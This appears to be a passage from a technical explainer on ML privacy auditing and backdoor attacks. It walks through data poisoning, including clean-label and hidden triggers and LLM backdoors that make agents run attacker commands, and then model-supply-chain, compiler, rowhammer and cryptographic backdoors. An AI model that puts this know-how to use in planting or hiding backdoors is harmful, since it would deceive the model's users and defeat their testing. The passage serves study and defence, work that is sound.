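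### What the guarantee leaves open

The unit that differential privacy protects may not match what people want to keep private. A patient with 40 discharge letters has little protection if the unit is one letter. The simplest general rule multiplies ε by the number of records a person has, so an ε of 0.5 per letter becomes 20 for the patient.

VaultGemma has a milder version of this problem. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the privacy guarantee covers each copy of a repeated sequence separately. By the same rule, a passage with seven copies has an ε of 14, which provides almost no formal protection. But the rule is pessimistic, and most of VaultGemma's data sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

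Protecting all of a user's data together avoids this. Google does so, with a user-level ε of 1, in one part of a system for studying how people use generative AI features, according to conference slides published by USENIX.

The guarantee also does not cover facts that recur across many people's records. A model may legitimately learn the usual dose of a drug this way, but it may also learn a doctor's private phone number that appears in 3,000 letters.

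In practice, the noise can also stop a model from learning repeated facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in the training data. The experiment was very small, so a large training run could behave differently.

If only the fine-tuning is private, the guarantee covers the hospital's letters but none of the original training data, which the model may already have memorised.

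Private training doesn't protect **data supplied at query time** either. If the hospital's assistant looks up old letters and puts them into the prompt, it can copy from them directly. *ScoreShield* (2026) protects the similarity scores that such a system uses to find relevant documents. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 55.46% with ordinary retrieval but 39.44% with private retrieval at ε = 1, below the baseline of about 46%. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is very weak.

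### What a customer can check

Providers have a reason to add less noise than they claim, since less noise makes the model more accurate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) makes this point and proposes that secure hardware certify the sampling rate, clipping length and noise.

Customers can't confirm a claim of private training by querying the model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest provider can alter any private training algorithm so that the resulting model reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key but looks normal to everyone else.

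*PAC to the Future* (2026) explains that Confidential-DPproof lets a provider prove to an auditor that it trained a model with DP-SGD, without revealing the data or the model. But the provider chooses the data, so it could include one patient's record 50 times under slightly different names and the proof would still be valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) suggests that independent parties could vouch for the data, with each record carrying a signature that ties it to one person.

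Google already uses secure hardware for this purpose. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains models for Google's Android keyboard on data from users' devices and lets outsiders verify the privacy guarantee. They report better accuracy at smaller values of ε than the previous system achieved.

### Testing a claim with planted records

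An empirical audit looks for evidence that ε is larger than the provider claims. The auditor trains many models, some with an unusual planted record (a "canary") and some without, and tries to tell which are which. If the test flags a share TPR of the models with the canary and a share FPR of those without it, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

With rates of 60% and 5% and a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false. The auditor also has to allow for chance. Even after a perfect score on 1,000 models of each kind, the true error rates could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence for each rate, so the audit can't prove an ε above about 5.8. *UniAud* (2025) describes this limit and audits a model with a single training run, which takes far less computing.

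Audits can only show that a guarantee is too weak. For standard DP-SGD, Modi and colleagues report that the best audits come within about 30% of the theoretical ε, so the theory doesn't overstate worst-case leakage by much. But when they added a filter that removes suspicious training examples, the audits found an ε of almost zero, while the proven limit stayed the same. Either the filter improves privacy, or the audits miss the remaining leakage. Similarly, an audit in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated an ε of 0.086 for a model trained with ε = 5.

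A hospital that fine-tunes a hosted model could test the provider's privacy claim itself. It could invent 200 letters, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and later guess from the model's answers which ones it had included. If the provider's claim of ε = 1 with a negligible δ is true, the hospital should get no more than about 73% right on average. If it got 180 of the 200 right, the claim would almost certainly be false, but 110 right could mean either that the training was private or that the test was too weak.

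## How poisoned training data plants a hidden trigger

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change a model, and poisoning attacks depend on such changes. Suppose a clinic that supplies scans to our X-ray service wants the trained classifier to label any pneumonia scan "healthy" if it has a small grey square in the corner. The clinic can't edit the model's parameters, but it supplies some of the training examples used to set them.

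### The trigger and the two tasks

Adding the square to a scan x is a simple operation:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

Δ is the trigger pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If a four-pixel scan has the values (100, 150, 200, 50), the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the trigger's last value is 128, then the result is (100, 150, 200, 128).

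The clinic adds the square to some pneumonia scans, labels them "healthy" and sends them in with its ordinary scans. Training then looks for parameters that solve

min_θ Σ_clean ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), t)

where y is the correct label and t is the attacker's label, here "healthy". *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) calls these the primary and secondary tasks. The training program treats them as one, because all the scans arrive in a single list.

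The two tasks hardly conflict. Ordinary scans have no grey square, so the model can learn to respond to the square without changing its other answers. If the hospital tests the classifier on 10,000 fresh scans, it measures only the primary task, and the accuracy will look normal. Even if one of those scans contained a similar square, the resulting error would lower the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A tester would have to guess the trigger to find the backdoor through accuracy tests.

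### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays another company to train a model and accepts the model if it does well on a private test set. A malicious company therefore has to plant the backdoor without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs.

BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST digits, using one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark as the trigger. The tests covered all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label.

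They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs to sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the detector to classify stop signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honestly trained model) | 90.0% | – |
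| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop isn't visible in the averages, but a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but a test on one sign is little evidence of how reliable it would be at other distances or in the rain.

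Many developers download a model and retrain part of it for their own task. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a model that started from a clean network, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. After retraining, the trigger still made errors more common but no longer produced an answer chosen by the attacker.

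An attacker can strengthen the effect before publishing the model. When the team multiplied the inputs to the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ones also fell, to 68.3%. This step requires access to the parameters, which a data supplier doesn't have. (The next section covers model files and hardware as routes for a backdoor.)

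### Faint patterns and ordinary glasses

A yellow square is easy to spot in a training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern k faintly into the whole picture instead:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

This is the trigger function with the mask set to α at every pixel. With α = 0.2, a pixel value of 100 and a pattern value of 200 give 120.

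The team attacked a face recognition model that covered 1,283 people, without using any knowledge of the model or its training photographs. They blended a hard-to-notice pattern of random noise into 115 photographs at α = 0.2 and labelled them all as one chosen person. The model's accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. When the attacker later blended the noise into other faces at the same strength, the model identified 53.7% of them as the chosen person. Blending it at α = 0.5 raised this to 97.4%. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training data, where people might inspect it, and make it stronger afterwards.

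The 115 poisoned photographs were a tiny share of the collection's roughly 600,000, but they all carried the same person's label. If that person already had an average number of photographs, about 470, the poisoned ones would make up roughly a fifth of the class.

The position of the poisoned examples may also matter. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) argues that relabelled examples near the decision boundary produce especially large parameter updates. It also argues that many attacks use more poisoned examples than they need because their designers find triggers by trial and error, without a theory of where poison has the most effect.

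Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, which an attacker can wear. When they edited purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. When they blended large, thin black frames into 57 photographs at α = 0.2, it succeeded only 7.25% of the time, probably because frames change a smaller part of the face.

Real glasses were harder to use than edited ones. Five people wore them in front of a camera, and the team tested each person on a model whose poisoned data included photographs of the other four. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked from every angle for two people, but for the other three, some angles still failed with 200 images.

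### Poisoned examples with correct labels

All these attacks put wrong labels on some images, so a radiologist who rechecked the clinic's scans could catch them. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every altered example still has a label that looks correct.

Simply adding the grey square to healthy scans and labelling them "healthy" tends to work badly, because the model can already recognise those scans as healthy, so learning the square helps it little. Turner, Tsipras and Madry published one remedy in 2018, which is to degrade the images so that their normal content is less useful and the model relies more on the trigger. An inspector might still find the trigger.

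Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training data altogether. Their attack uses the features that a network computes in its next-to-last layer, which the last layer turns into an answer. The attacker takes an image x_t from the target class (a healthy scan), and an image x_s from the source class (a pneumonia scan), adds the trigger to x_s, and looks for a poisoned image z that solves

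min_z ‖h(z) − h(T(x_s))‖₂²  subject to  ‖z − x_t‖∞ ≤ ε

Here h gives the features. The constraint keeps z looking like the healthy scan, while the minimisation makes z's features match those of the triggered pneumonia scan. PGD can solve this the same way it does for an adversarial example. The attacker labels z "healthy", a label anyone looking at the scan would agree with, and keeps the trigger secret.

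Suppose a network has only two features and answers "healthy" when their weighted sum is positive. A healthy scan has the features (2, 0), a pneumonia scan (−2, 0), and a pneumonia scan with the trigger (−2, 3). With the weights (1, 0), the three sums are 2, −2 and −2, so the trigger has no effect. The poisoned scans look healthy and are labeled "healthy", but their features are close to (−2, 3), so the model at first gets them wrong. Training corrects this by raising the second weight. When that weight reaches 1, the sums become 2, −2 and 1. The model still classifies ordinary scans correctly, but it now answers "healthy" for pneumonia scans with the trigger, although it never trained on one.

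A single poisoned image would make the backdoor work for little more than one source image with the trigger in one place, so Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. In each round, they draw new source images and paste the trigger at random positions. They then pair each poisoned image with a triggered image that has similar features, and adjust the poisoned image slightly to bring its features closer to those of the triggered one.

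### How well the hidden trigger worked

The main experiment used ten random pairs of ImageNet categories and AlexNet, an older image network. For each pair, the team added 100 poisoned images, with pixels changed by up to 16 brightness steps, to 800 ordinary images from the target class. They then retrained only the network's last layer to tell the two categories apart. The trigger was a patch of random colours, 30 by 30 pixels, covering 1.8% of the picture.

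Poisoning lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 99.3% to 98.2% and raised its misclassification rate on triggered source images from 1.3% to 56.3%. The BadNets method in the next table uses the same number of images, but the trigger is visible and the images are mislabeled.

| Poisoned images | Success of BadNets | Success of the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
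| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Hiding the trigger therefore reduced the attack's success rate very little in this setting, though results varied widely between category pairs. With 100 poisoned images, the success rate rose from 37.0% for a patch 15 pixels wide to 88.2% for one 60 pixels wide, possibly in part because a large patch can cover the object itself. Doubling the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 32 raised the success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

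A model that distinguishes only two categories is easy to attack because there is only one possible wrong answer. With 20 categories and 400 poisoned images, the attack made the model classify 69.3% of triggered images from one chosen category as the target category. Success fell to 30.7% when the triggered images could come from any category. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the success rate for one source category was 36%, and 63.4% with 1,000 poisoned images.

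The attack also needs a good match between the attacker's h and the victim's network. In the main experiment they were identical, because the victim started from a public network and kept every layer but the last. The team tested a weaker match by computing the poison on an earlier layer's features. Success was 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35.4% when they retrained the last three.

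*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the feature-matching attack stops working if the victim trains the whole network from scratch. The paper's replacement attack alters the poisoned images so that the parameter update they cause during training resembles the one that openly mislabelled, triggered images would cause. The attacker also selects which images to poison and retrains their own copy of the model while preparing them. The new attack worked on ImageNet networks trained from scratch, including ones whose details the attacker didn't know.

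The X-ray service is closer to the first case if it builds on a public network such as those in TorchXRayVision.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

Papers call a trigger hidden when people cannot see it in an input, when it is absent from the training set, or when the defender does not know what it is. Every backdoor trigger is hidden in the last sense until someone discovers it. A defender who finds the poisoned examples can often identify the trigger from them if they contain it.

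| Trigger | Can a person notice it in use? | Is it in the poisoned data? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or sticker, as in BadNets | Yes | Yes |
| Faint blended pattern | Hardly, at low strength | Yes |
| Slight warping of the whole image | Hardly | Yes |
| Glasses or another everyday object | Yes, but it looks innocent | Yes |
| Patch used by Saha and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Phrase in a text | Yes, but it may look innocent | Usually |

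Warping moves pixels instead of replacing them, so it doesn't fit the mask formula. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes WaNet, the best-known version, as changing each image differently, which defeats detectors that look for one fixed pattern.

Invisible triggers are hard to use in the physical world. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the attacker would have to interfere with the signal that reaches the model. This is much easier with a cloud API, since the attacker uploads the file and can set every pixel, but the service may spoil the trigger by resizing the image. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that fixed triggers are vulnerable when their appearance or position differs from those used in training.

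A language model can also learn a trigger that never appears in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of all tokens. The aim was to protect datasets, since an owner could use such a secret to prove that someone had trained a model on their data.

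### About 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, and even 0.1% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

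Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens each. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

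The team measured success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. It is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

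A plausible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to change how the model responds to it. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

The pattern held for other behaviours and for fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API.

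However, the pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and didn't include the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly when training continued on clean text. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible but warns that it doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

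### Harder behaviours need more poison

Three studies from 2026 support that caution. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden tool calls, which are requests to run outside software. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model reply in German when the user is called Michael. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became agents working in a command line. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

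| Study and largest model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, 8 billion | Answering in German | 500 | Worked, but 400 did not |
| *SilentCall*, 4 billion | Hidden tool call | 1,000 | Often worked, but never below 750 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | Running a command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
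| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | Running a command | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | Running a command | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |

The studies used different models and training stages, so the counts are only a rough guide to how difficult each behaviour is. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, which makes the attack look stronger than it would if each prompt were tried once. The 1.4% figure comes from one training run.

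In both fine-tuning studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, within limits. In *SilentCall*, attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the effect of 1,500 poisoned examples stayed in the same range with up to 400,000 clean ones, but the effect of 500 weakened once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Clean data can also help the attacker. Training one model on 15,000 poisoned examples alone produced no backdoor, while training it on 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked 92% of the time in a single run. *SilentCall* suggests that one role of the clean examples is to teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

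The backdoor in the agent experiment survived three stages of clean training after pretraining, which fills one of the gaps that Souly and colleagues left. It was also stronger in larger models trained on the same data. With the ordinary trigger, a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Without the trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

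### Can an outsider get poison into the data?

A clinic can send its scans directly to the X-ray service, but a stranger has to get text or pictures into a collection that someone else assembles. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways this could have happened.

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a web domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. This attack didn't use a trigger, but it shows that 1,000 images can affect a model even if the attacker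 can't edit the captions.

The second route is through Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but articles were copied into the snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that this could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English articles, ignoring account bans and limits on editing.

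They looked for signs that anyone had used the first route against two of the image collections and found none. After their warning, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if a file changes, so that users can discard any picture that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Holding a Wikipedia snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of vandalism removed in time from about 50% to 90%.

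Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that needs no purchase or precise timing, namely public comment sections. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages and ran them through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

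0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automation. But this estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, and moderators would presumably delete many of the posts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish like that in the 250-document experiment, but about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison survived.

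Even if poisoned data gets into training, its effect may fade when the model is later fine-tuned on clean data. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the poisoned behaviour, possibly because the behaviour they studied depended on a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean conversations can correct a general preference, but it does little to remove a response to a trigger that never appears in them.

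## How a backdoored model reaches a cloud service

The clinic in the previous section could only add examples to the training data. People who handle the model, or the software and machines that run it, can plant a trigger more directly. Suppose a company builds our X-ray service from a publicly available neural network. It hires a contractor to train the network further, compiles the result for its graphics processors (GPUs), and stores the file until the service loads it. Someone could alter the model at any of these steps.

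| Step | Who could alter the model | Access needed | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The contractor | Control of the data, code or random numbers | Working attacks, and proofs for some kinds of model |
| Downloaded base model | The publisher, or someone who takes over its name | An account on a public repository | Working backdoors, and name takeovers that reached real cloud catalogues |
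| Fine-tuning job | The customer, a data supplier or the provider | Ability to add examples or edit the tuned model | Backdoors planted through a commercial API |
| Conversion or compilation | Whoever supplies or runs the software | Ability to change the software or its output | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Storage | Anyone who can replace the file | Write permission | Needs no special technique |
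| Memory during use | Another program on the same machine | Ability to run code there, and usually the weights | Triggers planted on desktop computers, and damaged models on a GPU |

A contractor can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, changing the loss function or editing the weights by hand. The contractor can also delete the poisoned examples before handing over the data, so a customer who inspects it finds nothing wrong.

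A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can backdoor the tuned copy, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor harms other people only if the customer offers them the tuned model, for example as a medical assistant that hospitals subscribe to.

### Backdoors that wait for a new task

A company that adapts a public network often keeps its early layers and trains only the last ones. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yao and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this practice by planting a backdoor in the public network that targets a class the network doesn't yet have.

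Suppose the network has no output for tuberculosis, but the attacker expects hospitals to add one. The attacker collects tuberculosis scans and trains the early layers so that any scan with the trigger produces the same features as those scans. The published network still has no tuberculosis output, so a tester can't find a trigger that causes this diagnosis. Later, a company adds the output and trains a new last layer on clean tuberculosis scans. That layer learns to connect the features of tuberculosis scans with the diagnosis, so the network now also diagnoses tuberculosis in scans with the trigger.

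The company's own data are clean, so inspecting them doesn't help. Yao and colleagues tried four defences and found that only retraining more of the layers was effective, though this can lower accuracy.

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends largely on whether it changes the features that the trigger uses. Retraining on clean data weakened Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents survived it. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has removed any backdoor from a model it downloaded.

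### A familiar name with a different model behind it

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, identifies each model by its author's name and a model name. If an author deletes their account, someone else can register the author's name and upload a different model under the same model name. Software that downloads the model by name alone will then fetch the replacement.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this problem extended to cloud catalogues. In Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they found models whose original authors no longer had accounts on Hugging Face. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model. When they deployed it from the catalogue, code in the upload gave them access to the environment that served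 the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited reach.

Google's Kaggle also listed vulnerable models, and thousands of open-source projects referred to model names that could be registered again. Transferred models are harder to notice than deleted ones because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner. The redirection works until an attacker registers the old name.

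The researchers ran code but didn't plant a trigger in any weights. An attacker who can replace the whole model could also plant a trigger, and a replacement that answers normally would attract less attention than one that opens a connection to an outside server.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no specific fix by either company and say the risk remains. They advise developers to request one exact version of a model or to keep a checked copy in their own storage.

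### Backdoors outside the weights

A model also includes its architecture, which specifies the operations it performs and how they connect. These connected operations form the computation graph, where an attacker can hide a backdoor without changing any weights.

For example, an attacker could add a branch to the X-ray classifier that checks whether the corner pixels alternate between black and white. If they do, the branch subtracts 10 from the pneumonia logit. A logit of 2 becomes −8, and the confidence falls from 88% to 0.03%. On other scans the branch has no effect. The branch would still work even if the company retrained the network from scratch on perfect data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor that survives complete retraining in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022).

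Someone who reads the graph carefully can spot a branch as crude as this one, but a compiler can add one after that review. The compiler translates the graph into instructions for a particular processor and often merges or reorders operations, so engineers expect its output to look different from the original. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford and colleagues inserted a backdoor during compilation. Checks on the data, the training process or the original model can't find this backdoor because it doesn't exist until the compiler runs.

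### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model after the service has loaded it. A rowhammer attack can flip bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. If those bits belong to the model's weights, the running model changes while the stored file stays the same.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, used this to plant a trigger on real hardware. They flipped 10 of a small classifier's 2.2 million bits, and the trigger worked 92% of the time. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed only one flip. Their attack, OneFlip, relies on how computers store numbers. A standard 32-bit weight has a sign, an eight-bit exponent e and a fraction m, and its size is

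2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For a weight of 0.75, the exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction m is 0.5. Flipping the last bit of e changes e to 127 and the weight to 1.5. Flipping the first bit of e would make the weight about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and ruin the model.

OneFlip searches the last layer for positive weights whose exponent bits start with 0 and contain exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 sets the stored exponent to 127, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2, which is large for this layer. The attacker then computes a trigger that strongly raises the feature this weight multiplies. If the feature is 0.1 on ordinary images and 10 on images with the trigger, a weight of 1.5 adds 0.15 to the target class's score in the first case and 15 in the second.

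Across four image classifiers, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14.3% of the time and the flip alone 10.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The attacker needs to know the weights and to run a program on the machine that holds them. Li and colleagues met both conditions on two desktop computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, where they first mapped which memory cells could flip. They judge the practical risk to be low because many companies keep their models secret and attackers may struggle to get onto the right machine. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that a backdoor designed for one device may fail on another because memory chips vary, and that unintended flips nearby can weaken the trigger or lower the model's accuracy.

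Retraining makes the attack harder because it changes the weights. After five more rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the average success rate across possible weights and triggers was about 13%. The best combination still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who didn't know the new weights would have to find it by trial and error.

### From a desktop to a shared GPU

Most large cloud models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. A single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

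This attack sabotaged the models without planting a trigger. The models used 16-bit weights, and the attack flipped the first bit of the exponent, which turns 0.75 into 49,152. A value that large can dominate the calculation for any input. A hospital would soon notice that its classifier had stopped working, whereas OneFlip's changes hardly affect ordinary scans.

The attacker must run code on a GPU that customers take turns using, so a customer who can only upload scans to an API can't carry out the attack. Someone who rents time on a shared GPU might be able to if error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits that let these cards correct one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. NVIDIA recommends ECC as a defense against rowhammer, but it takes up memory and can slow the GPU, and some cloud providers let customers disable it.

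ECC no longer seems sufficient on these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four GPU models with GDDR6 memory and produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. With ECC enabled on an A6000, they caused about one crash an hour. ECC missed some of the other errors. It detected the rest, but the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds afterwards, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. The team used both the missed and the detected errors to gain administrator-level control of the system. That would presumably let an attacker rewrite any weight in memory, without needing a bit flip to land on it.

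The team rented its other three GPU models from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn ECC on. NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice on August 25, 2026. These experiments don't show how vulnerable the A100 and H100 are, because those data-centre GPUs use a different kind of memory, HBM.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a model can contain a backdoor that a customer cannot detect even by testing the finished model thoroughly.

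Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible. A malicious contractor adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer.

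In an X-ray, the lowest bit of some pixel values could hold the signature. The attacker signs the rest of the scan and writes the signature into those bits, which changes each of these values by at most one brightness step. An ordinary scan would practically never contain a valid signature by chance, so the hospital could send millions of test scans and get the same answers as from a model without the backdoor.

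The theorem is that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one by sending inputs and reading outputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one without the key.

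This guarantee applies only to black-box testers. Someone who reads the model's code might well spot the signature checker, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Resizing or compressing the scan could destroy the signature, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make it less fragile.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers and reports considerable computing overhead.

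Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, making it only modestly larger, so that gradient descent doesn't change it. A customer would notice if the whole model stopped learning, but the attacker may need to protect only the part that checks inputs for the trigger.

### When the tester can see every weight

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, because the tester gets the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. One type computes

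h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

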